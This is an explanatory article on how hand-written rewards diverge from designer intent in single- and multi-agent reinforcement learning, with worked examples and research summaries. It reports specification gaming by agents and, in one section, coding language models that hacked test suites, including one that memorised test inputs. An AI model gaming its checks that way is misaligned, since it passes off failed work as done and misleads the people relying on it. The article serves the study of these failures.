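# Gaps between designer intent and the reward optimised in multi-agent reinforcement learning

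## What separates a designer's intent from the reward that agents optimise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, and the agent finds its own way to obtain it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once in a shared environment, so each agent's actions change what the others experience. Engineers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily program it, such as a walking robot's leg movements or a drone swarm's coordination.

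The designer controls the agents' behaviour only indirectly, through the reward. Training pushes the agents towards whatever increases that reward, which usually captures only part of what the designer intended. The mismatch is harder to foresee with several agents, because the resulting behaviour depends on how their actions combine.

### From one learner to several

At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent can ignore the history. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives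 the probability that it picks each action in each state.

A good policy earns a lot over the whole run, even if the next step pays nothing. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, give the expected return of a policy from state $s$ as

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in the environment and the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$ to the return. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the reward function, so it searches for the policy with the highest expected return using only the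 states and rewards it has observed so far.

The formula rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) argue that this hypothesis needs extending when there are several agents. A system's goal does not reduce to one agent's return, and agents that each maximise their own return may produce a poor collective outcome.

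The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward function $R_i$. The agents act simultaneously, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on all of their actions. Their policies form a joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$. The formula above gives agent $i$'s expected return, $v_i^{\pi}(s)$, when the rewards are agent $i$'s and the joint policy chooses the actions.

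For a lone agent, "the best policy" has a plain meaning. In a Markov game the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, and game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium: a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$v_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\geq\; v_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

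where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock invites its opponent to always play paper, and then has reason to change. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability one third. The definition concerns stability. It carries no promise that the outcome is good for the agents, let alone for the designer.

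A designer also cannot count on learners reaching an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that unchanged single-agent methods can correctly treat the other agents as part of the environment while those agents' policies stay fixed, but not while all the agents are learning at once. The monograph also covers impossibility results showing that no "uncoupled" learning procedure, one whose updates ignore the other agents' rewards, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

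The designer also decides how the agents' rewards relate to one another. Under a team reward, all agents receive the same number at every step, so none can raise its return without raising everyone's. Under individual rewards, each agent receives its own. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources on a grid, with a small penalty for every step. With a team reward, the best plan is to divide the resources and finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent may do better by going first for the resource nearest its rival, even though collecting everything then takes longer. Changing the reward scheme can change behaviour considerably even in the same environment. Maisonhaute and colleagues summarise experiments by Tampuu and colleagues (2017) on the video game Pong, in which agents with strictly opposed rewards learned angled shots off the walls and rallies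 were shorter than under other reward schemes.

### What the designer wants, what the designer writes, what training produces

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday talk about a system's "goal". The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants. In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the objective the designer actually builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or a misplaced mug. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system runs.

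Misspecification is a mismatch between the ideal specification and the design specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) traces this usage to Ortega and Maini (2018). The mismatch exists once the designer writes the objective down, even if no agent ever trains on it. Observed behaviour can expose it, but it can stay hidden if, for instance, nobody places a fragile object in the mug robot's way during testing.

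Formal work usually represents the designer's intent as a separate reward function. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, and the agent optimises a proxy $\hat{r}$ that only approximates it. Experimenters do something similar. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as intended. The training reward is then the proxy reward, and the hidden function is the true reward. Even this "true" reward is written by a person and can leave out things that matter, but it lets researchers measure the gap.

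Reward hacking, or specification gaming, happens when an agent scores highly on the written objective through behaviour the designer did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Picking up the block and placing it was difficult, so the agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue one.

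A reward can be wrong without any agent having exploited the error, perhaps because the loophole is hard to find. Skalse and colleagues (2022) formalised this distinction by asking when a reward function admits a hacking policy relative to the true objective. The sign of hacking is a change of policy that raises the expected return under the proxy reward and lowers it under the true one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) applies this framing to a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the two rewards, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly.

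The scope of "the specification" is partly a matter of convention. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment, so they also count a simulated robot exploiting a physics bug as gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and environmental constraints together define a task.

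### Failures of the objective and failures of learning

Bad behaviour after training does not by itself show that the reward was wrong. Kenton and colleagues divide one approach to getting agents to behave as intended into two steps, defining an objective that captures what people want and then optimising it, and either step can go wrong. Even with a good reward, an agent may train too little, settle on a mediocre policy that more exploration would improve, or meet situations that its training never covered. These are failures of learning, whereas misspecification refers only to faults in the objective.

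One way to tell a failure of learning from a faulty objective is to imagine a stronger learner. More practice and better algorithms tend to reduce a failure of learning, but they don't fix a faulty objective and may make its effects worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that, given even a slight misspecification, a very good algorithm might find an intricate and unwanted solution that a poorer one would miss. In the Lego case, the learning algorithm succeeded, because flipping the block earned the specified reward.

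The diagnosis is harder with several agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents on a team reward, one of which walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up. Both receive +1, so the agent that walked away may learn to do so again. This credit assignment problem is a failure of learning, because the team reward still ranks the joint policies correctly. Each agent's best policy also changes as the others learn. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a reward function that produces cooperation at training iteration 1000 and defection at iteration 2000, as the policies shift.

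Whether the reward is to blame for such a shift depends on whether the intended behaviour is an equilibrium under the rewards as written. If it is an equilibrium but the agents behave differently, the learning process or the choice among several equilibria is at least partly responsible. If it is not, some agent gains by abandoning the intended behaviour, so capable learners will tend to drift away from it even when they start there, and the designer has to change the rewards.

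### The wildfire task

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) argue in *HYPRL* for replacing hand-written rewards with formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. They use a small rescue problem in which two agents, a firefighter and a medic, start in the same corner of a 3 by 3 grid. Three cells are on fire, and one of the two victims is in a burning cell.

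| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | g: victim | h | i: fire |
| Middle row | d | e | f: fire and victim |
| Bottom row | a: both agents start | b | c: fire |

On each step an agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put. The firefighter must put out all three fires, and the medic must rescue both victims. The two must always stay within communication range, at most two cells apart. The medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire, so the rescue at f has to wait.

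The hand-written reward turns these requirements into points: +50 for each fire extinguished, +10 for each victim rescued, −100 when the agents are out of range and −100 when the medic is in a burning cell. These values don't specify which agent receives the points. Both agents could receive all of them as a team reward, or each could receive points only for its own job, in which case the firefighter would gain nothing from rescues.

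Every requirement appears somewhere in that list. If each fire and each victim earns points only once, and later points count as much as early ones, the maximum of 170 goes to a complete rescue without violations. But if the firefighter walks a–b–c–f–i and puts out every fire while the medic goes to the centre cell e and stays there, the pair rescues nobody and still collects 150 points, 88 per cent of the maximum, because e never burns and no cell is more than two steps from it. A pair that rescues both victims but leaves the fire at i burning collects only 120, although most people who send a medic into a wildfire would prefer that outcome.

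A team that stalls at 150 points has also failed to learn, since 170 was available. But the reward determines how many points each shortfall loses, and with these amounts, abandoning the victims loses the fewest. The penalties also discourage rescue. Both rescues together earn 20 points and a single violation loses 100, so a medic with more than a one-in-five chance of a violation on the way loses points on average by trying. A half-trained medic could easily face those odds, and staying at e would then seem sensible.

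Adding all rewards and penalties into one sum also lets agents offset things the designer meant to forbid. Two extinguished fires cancel the penalty for one entry into a burning cell, although the rule said the medic may never enter one. Discounting also makes the return depend on when each event happens. With $\gamma$ below 1, putting out a fire one step later reduces the return five times as much as rescuing a victim one step later at the same point in the run, so the reward can favour a route that suits the firefighter while a victim waits. A designer who chose the values 50 and 10 may not have intended that trade-off.

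## In what ways can a hand-written reward be wrong?

The wildfire reward covers every requirement of the task but still goes wrong because its amounts are poorly chosen. Rewards can also fail by measuring the wrong thing, measuring it in too few places, or leaving something out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls the first three of these errors misweighting, ontological error and wrong scope, and illustrates each with an example from road traffic.

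### Misweighting, ontological error and wrong scope

In misweighting, the proxy reward covers the same concerns as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose a traffic planner wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A reward that includes both but penalises hard acceleration too little will allow too much pollution.

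The wildfire reward has this fault. Hsu and colleagues point out that +50 per fire and +10 per victim send the firefighter along the quickest route past the fires, a–b–c–f–i. The medic has to stay within two cells, so it paces between a and d before it can reach the victim at g. In another plan that breaks no rules, the firefighter walks a–b–e–f–c–f–i and the medic walks a–d–g–h–e–f. Each rescue then happens two steps sooner and the last fire goes out two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

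| Plan | Fires out at steps | Victims rescued at steps | Return at +50 per fire, +10 per victim | Return at +10 per fire, +50 per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest route past the fires | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 7 | 134.6 | 87.4 |
| Earlier rescues | 3, 4, 6 | 2, 5 | 122.0 | 99.1 |

Swapping the two amounts reverses the ranking, although both versions of the reward mention the same events.

An ontological error occurs when the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the concept the designer has in mind. For example, a planner could define congestion as a long average commute or as a low average velocity, but an agent can sometimes improve one while making the other worse. In the wildfire task, a designer might count each of the medic's arrivals at a victim's cell as a rescue, without checking whether the victim is still there. The medic could then step back and forth between d and g and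 collect 10 points on every second step.

*AI Finds A Way* describes a flawed reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test in which each learning agent controls one unit of an army. The designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy, but to speed up learning they also rewarded damage to enemy units' health or shields. Units of one enemy race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, because damage earned reward whether or not it brought victory closer.

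A proxy has the wrong scope when it measures a suitable quantity over only part of the space or time that matters. A city that cannot afford to monitor every road might measure velocity only on its highways, and so push congestion onto local streets. In the wildfire task, if the reward relies on a camera that covers only cells c and f, the firefighter has no reason to visit the fire at i. If the designer checks only at the end of the run whether the medic is in a burning cell, the medic can cross any number of fires on the way without penalty.

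### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues tested how such errors affect trained agents. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and scored the results with a separate true reward. The tasks were:

- **Traffic:** driving autonomous cars among simulated human drivers.
- **Pandemic:** tightening or relaxing social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
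- **Riverraid:** flying a plane in an Atari video game.
- **Blood glucose:** giving insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

For each proxy, they varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task. The table shows whether they found that the true reward fell, and whether the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew.

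| Task | Form of error | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Velocity measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
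| Pandemic | Ontological | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and four of those involved a sudden change, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the true reward, compared with three of the four ontological ones. That difference is weak evidence about rewards in general, because the cases are few and all hand-made. A "no" in the table covers only the effect of network size. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

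Two of the five failures depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low. They did worse on the true reward because it included the political harm of restricting people before there were visible signs of infection. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient who put health first would have preferred the larger network's treatment.

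In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were clearly positively correlated across runs of the same agent, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. A designer who compares the two on ordinary behaviour may therefore be falsely reassured, because training pushes the agent towards the unusual behaviour on which they differ.

### How stopping cars raised the average speed

The clearest of the five failures occurred in a simulation of a ramp joining a highway. Simulated human drivers controlled most of the cars, driving as fast as they could but slowing when they came too close to the car in front. The learned policy controlled the acceleration of the autonomous cars, including those on the ramp. The true reward favoured a short average commute, and the proxy replaced commute time with the average velocity of all the cars.

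When a ramp car merges, the cars behind it on the highway have to slow down. The smaller networks merged with only a slight disturbance, while the larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp. This raised the average velocity, because the highway cars kept their speed and greatly outnumbered the stopped cars. The average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

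Both averages can rise together, as in this invented example. Twenty highway cars and one ramp car each have 600 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, the highway cars average 24 metres per second and the ramp car averages 15. If the ramp car stops instead, the highway cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the ramp car is still waiting when the run ends after 300 seconds.

| | Average velocity | Average commute |
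|---|---|---|
| Ramp car merges | (20 × 24 + 15) / 21 = 23.6 m/s | (20 × 25 + 40) / 21 = 25.7 s |
| Ramp car stops | (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6 m/s | (20 × 20 + 300) / 21 = 33.3 s |

The proxy reward, average velocity, limits the penalty for leaving a car stopped, because the car's velocity cannot drop below zero. The true reward has no such limit, because it penalises commute time, which keeps growing for as long as the car waits.

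Anyone who watched only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Pan and colleagues concluded that more capable agents often earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. They found broadly the same pattern whether they varied network size, training time, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. Later work supports this conclusion but shows that the relationship is more complicated.

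Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offered a geometric explanation for sudden changes. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The policy's expected return is then a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. The possible values of $\eta^{\pi}$ form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Optimisation moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This may raise the true reward too, until the path meets a face and has to turn. The proxy can then keep rising while the true reward falls. A small change in the reward can also send the policy to a different corner.

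Karwowski and colleagues varied how hard the algorithm optimised the proxy in small artificial environments, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. They drew the rewards at random, so the figure does not estimate how often human designers make such mistakes. Pan and colleagues' main experiments varied the size of the network rather than how hard the algorithm optimised the proxy.

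Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that write code, for which the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the written specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the drop in pass rate from the visible tests to the hidden ones.

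All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, contrary to what Pan and colleagues' results would suggest, but no model's gap was zero. Large gaps were more common on long tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

However, the measure combines two kinds of failure. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. Other programs had features that worked separately but not together, and a weak model may produce such a program because it cannot build a better one. Greater ability could reduce this second kind of failure without reducing exploits.

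Other results suggest that the type of training matters as well as general ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes a controlled comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling model that had further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, gives exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. The review calls this evidence suggestive, but does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also cites a 2025 finding by Taylor and colleagues that training a model on harmless reward hacks made it exploit new tasks and sometimes behave harmfully in unrelated ways.

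*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in its coding environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed, when probed directly, a measurable understanding of how to exploit the evaluator. Instruction training seemed to strengthen this understanding, while safety training partly kept the models from acting on it. A model may therefore be able to exploit a reward without doing so, so a low rate of observed hacking is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

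These studies all concern single agents or models. Even in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, one policy controlled all the autonomous cars, and the human drivers followed a fixed model. None shows the effects of a flawed reward when several agents learn against one another.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A reward can also lack a term for something the designer wants. In practice this differs from misweighting, because a designer cannot adjust a term that never occurred to anyone, though one could call it a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues have no separate category for missing terms, and they classify the pandemic reward that ignored political cost as an ontological error.

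*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example with several learners, a hide-and-seek experiment. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. On each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40 per cent the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward.

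In early versions the playing space had no boundary. Some hiders picked up a box or wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away for the rest of the game. This earned them the reward because they stayed hidden, but the designers had wanted a contest within the play area and had not specified this. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders always won this way. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's account of the experiment, reports that the behaviour appeared only "in rare cases". The designers added walls and a penalty of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square.

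The agents then went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could move the box by gripping it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

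Other exploits also relied on the simulated physics. Hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls so that seekers could not reach the ramps, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In these cases the reward matched the aim of the game, since the agents were hiding and seeking. The error was in the environment, which Krakovna and colleagues count as part of the specification.

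Box surfing also shows why competition makes loopholes harder to find in advance. The physics allowed it from the start, but seekers had little to gain from it while they could drag a ramp straight to a shelter. It became useful once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, so designers who watched every early game could still have missed the problem.

An unexpected strategy is not always clearly a fault. In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food and lost 3 points for each pellet the seekers took. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner before play began and walled them in with boxes. This protected the food well, and it counts as reward hacking only if the designers intended the seekers to have a fair chance.

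*AI Finds A Way* describes a StarCraft example that is easier to judge. Researchers trained a team of agents without any intermediate rewards, and its returns rose as expected. But the agents had learned to run outside the area in which they controlled their units, where the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. The researchers had never stated that the agents should do the fighting themselves, and they fixed the problem by changing how the boundary worked.

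### Requirements about the past

A designer may state every requirement clearly and still be unable to express one of them as a standard reward. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, so it can fail to capture a requirement that depends on earlier events.

A reward cannot enforce a rule that depends on information missing from the state. The medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire, but suppose the state records only where the two agents are. The firefighter is at i, and the medic steps from e into f. If the firefighter arrived by a–b–c–f–i, the fire at f is out and the move is allowed. If the firefighter took a–d–e–h–i, f is still burning and the move breaks the rule. The positions and actions are the same in both cases, so the reward must be the same too. The −100 penalty works only if the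 state also records which cells are burning.

Consistency over time can cause the same problem. Suppose the medic alternates between two relay posts and chooses radio channel 1 or 2 at each. The designer does not mind which channel the medic uses, as long as it is the same at both posts. Let $V_{ij}$ be the return from using channel $i$ at the first post and $j$ at the second. The medic visits the posts on the same schedule whatever it chooses, so the return is a sum of two separate parts:

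$$V_{ij} = w_1 R(\text{post}_1, i) + w_2 R(\text{post}_2, j)$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend only on the schedule and the discount factor. It follows that

$$V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}$$

If the two consistent policies earn 10 each, the two inconsistent ones earn 20 in total, so at least one inconsistent policy earns 10 or more. No reward values can make both consistent policies earn more than either inconsistent one.

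This is a relabelled version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function works. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

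It is less clear how much this limit matters in practice. One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples requires a reward to separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that neither policy can then have a higher value. Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments. In nearly all the settings they tried, a reward could express only some of the sets, and it could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment shows that the limit is not confined to a few contrived cases, though random sets may not resemble the tasks that designers care about.

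One way around the limit is to reward channel 1 only, but this rules out acceptable behaviour. Another is to include the last channel used in the state, so that the reward can depend on it. A third is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of signals can always characterise a given set of non-random policies, although an agent then has more than one return to maximise.

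### Which errors can careful writing avoid?

Careful design helps most when the designer knows the right quantity and can measure it. In a traffic simulator, the designer can measure commute time and base the reward on it, which removes the incentive to block the ramp. Outside a simulator, the right quantity may be too expensive or too vague to measure. Pan and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, whose engineers rely on clicks and viewing time because users' well-being is hard to measure. Errors of scope can arise in a similar way, when a city knows that it should monitor every street but lacks the money to do it.

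Designers can often avoid badly wrong weights too. Comparing the returns of a few plausible plans, as in the first table above, would show that the wildfire reward favours fighting fires over helping victims. Finding exact weights is harder, because people rarely have a fixed rate for trading one concern against another.

Missing requirements are harder still. A thorough designer will forget fewer of them but cannot show that the list is complete, and opposing agents may uncover a gap only after long training. Karwowski and colleagues also summarise a theoretical result from Skalse and colleagues (2022), which showed that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking, whatever the environment and the true reward.

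Rewriting the reward cannot capture a requirement about the past unless the designer also changes the state or the type of reward. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. The designer must give it a complete model of a finite environment and specify explicitly which behaviour is acceptable, but designers often can do neither. The result may also not carry over to other environments, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

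## Why can reasonable rewards for each agent produce bad group behaviour?

Most of the errors described so far could mislead a single agent. With several agents, the group can do badly even when each agent's reward is sensible for its own job, because the effect of one agent's action depends on what the others do.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) described the general problem of choosing a reward for each agent so that, when the agents pursue those rewards, the system scores highly on a group objective, which rates its overall behaviour. They compared the designer to a government, but a government using antitrust law can only add incentives to the wishes people already have, while the designer of artificial agents writes their entire reward. Even with that freedom, the obvious choices of reward often fail to produce a high score on the group objective.

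### Factored rewards and learnable rewards

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, set two requirements for an agent's reward. It should be factored, meaning that if the other agents' actions stay fixed, an agent that raises its own reward never lowers the group objective. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own action, so the agent can tell which of its choices increased its reward.

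*COSAC* (2026), a study of credit assignment in cooperative teams, defines factoredness precisely. Let $G(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the group objective when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. The reward $R_i$ is factored if, for every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$ and whatever the others do,

$$\operatorname{sgn}\left[R_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i, a_{-i})\right] = \operatorname{sgn}\left[G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})\right]$$

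where sgn keeps only the sign of a number. A switch of action that helps the agent must help the group, and one that hurts the agent must hurt the group.

Learnability is a ratio of signal to noise. In simplified form, it is

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid a_i'] - \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid a_i]\,\right|}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of } R_i \text{ for a fixed own action}}}$$

The numerator measures how much the agent's own choice changes its average reward. The denominator measures how much the reward varies for other reasons, mainly the other agents' choices.

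Suppose three robots each choose between site A, worth 10, and site B, worth 6. The group earns the value of each visited site once, however many robots go there, so it can earn at most 16. A designer might reward each robot with the value of the site it visits. This reward is perfectly learnable, since A always gives 10 and B always gives 6. But all three robots go to A, and the group earns 10. The reward is not factored, because a robot that moved from A to B would raise the group's earnings to 16 while cutting its own reward from 10 to 6.

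A team reward, which gives every robot the group's total, is automatically factored but has poor learnability. Tumer and Wolpert point out that the other agents' effects on a team reward dilute each agent's own, and that this gets worse as the group grows.

The two requirements conflict because an action's value to the group usually depends on what the other agents do. Going to A adds 10 if nobody else is there and nothing if somebody is. A factored reward must therefore vary with the other robots' choices, and that variation is noise to a robot trying to judge its own choice. The conflict disappears when the agents' contributions simply add up. For example, if each robot had its own sites, its earnings would be both factored and perfectly learnable.

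### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Tumer and Wolpert's solution is to keep the group objective in the reward but subtract a part that the agent cannot influence. The simplest version is the difference reward, the group's value with the agent minus the group's value without it:

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i})$$

A robot alone at A receives 10, because the group would earn 10 less without it. A robot that shares A receives nothing, because the group would earn the same without it. For the same reason, a robot at B receives 6 if it is alone and nothing if it shares.

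| Robots at A | Robots at B | Group earns | Difference reward at A | Difference reward at B | Can a robot gain by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 each | – | Yes, from 0 to 6 at B |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 each | 6 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 0 each | No |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | – | 0 each | Yes, from 0 to 10 at A |

The robots have eight possible joint choices. Only the six that cover both sites are equilibria, and each of those six earns 16. The result covers only pure equilibria, in which no robot chooses at random.

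The difference reward is factored in every problem of this kind. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so it cancels when the agent switches:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

*COSAC* proves the same property for teams whose members act in turn, where the subtracted term may depend on what earlier teammates did.

However, factoredness does not guarantee the best outcome. It ensures only that at an equilibrium no agent can raise the group objective by switching alone. Suppose there are just two robots, and a third site, C, yields 30 if both go there and nothing if only one does. With one robot at A and the other at B, the group earns 16, and either robot would lower that total by going to C alone. The robots can therefore stay at 16 even though they could earn 30 by moving to C together.

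The same cancellation shows that the team reward and the difference reward have exactly the same equilibria, but the difference reward can make learning faster. In an example with ten trios of robots, each trio has its own sites A and B, and every robot chooses at random, as it might early in training. Going to A instead of B raises the group's total by 1 on average. If each robot receives the total for all ten trios, factors other than its own choice give its reward a standard deviation of about 11.4. The difference reward cancels out the other nine trios, which reduces the standard deviation to about 3.6. A robot on the team reward would therefore need roughly ten times as many trials to detect that A is better. With a single trio, the two rewards happen to be equally noisy.

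Tumer and Wolpert also proposed a refined version, the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average value the group would have earned across the agent's possible actions. It reduces the noise for a single trio too, from about 3.6 to 2.9, but the average can be difficult to compute. Comparing the agent's action with a fixed default is easier, and the reward stays factored whichever default the designer picks.

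They tested these rewards on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it in a combined reading, and the group aimed to bring the average error as close to zero as possible. Over runs of 200 steps, agents on the team reward learned poorly, agents on the aristocrat utility did best, and a simple search that kept any improvement fell in between. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility beat the search by up to a factor of twenty. The reward with a fixed default did not share this advantage, and its results improved with more devices at about the same rate as those of random choice. The strongest evidence is therefore for the aristocrat utility, which is harder to compute, and it comes from a task where each agent makes one decision per step with no lasting consequences.

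In a Markov game, removing an agent can change everything that happens afterwards, so the designer needs a simulator or a learned model to estimate what the group would have achieved without it. Difference rewards also do not divide the group's earnings among the agents. With two robots at A and one at B, the difference rewards are 0, 0 and 6, although the group earned 16. Garrido-Merchán relates credit assignment to the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Here it gives 5, 5 and 6, which add up to 16.

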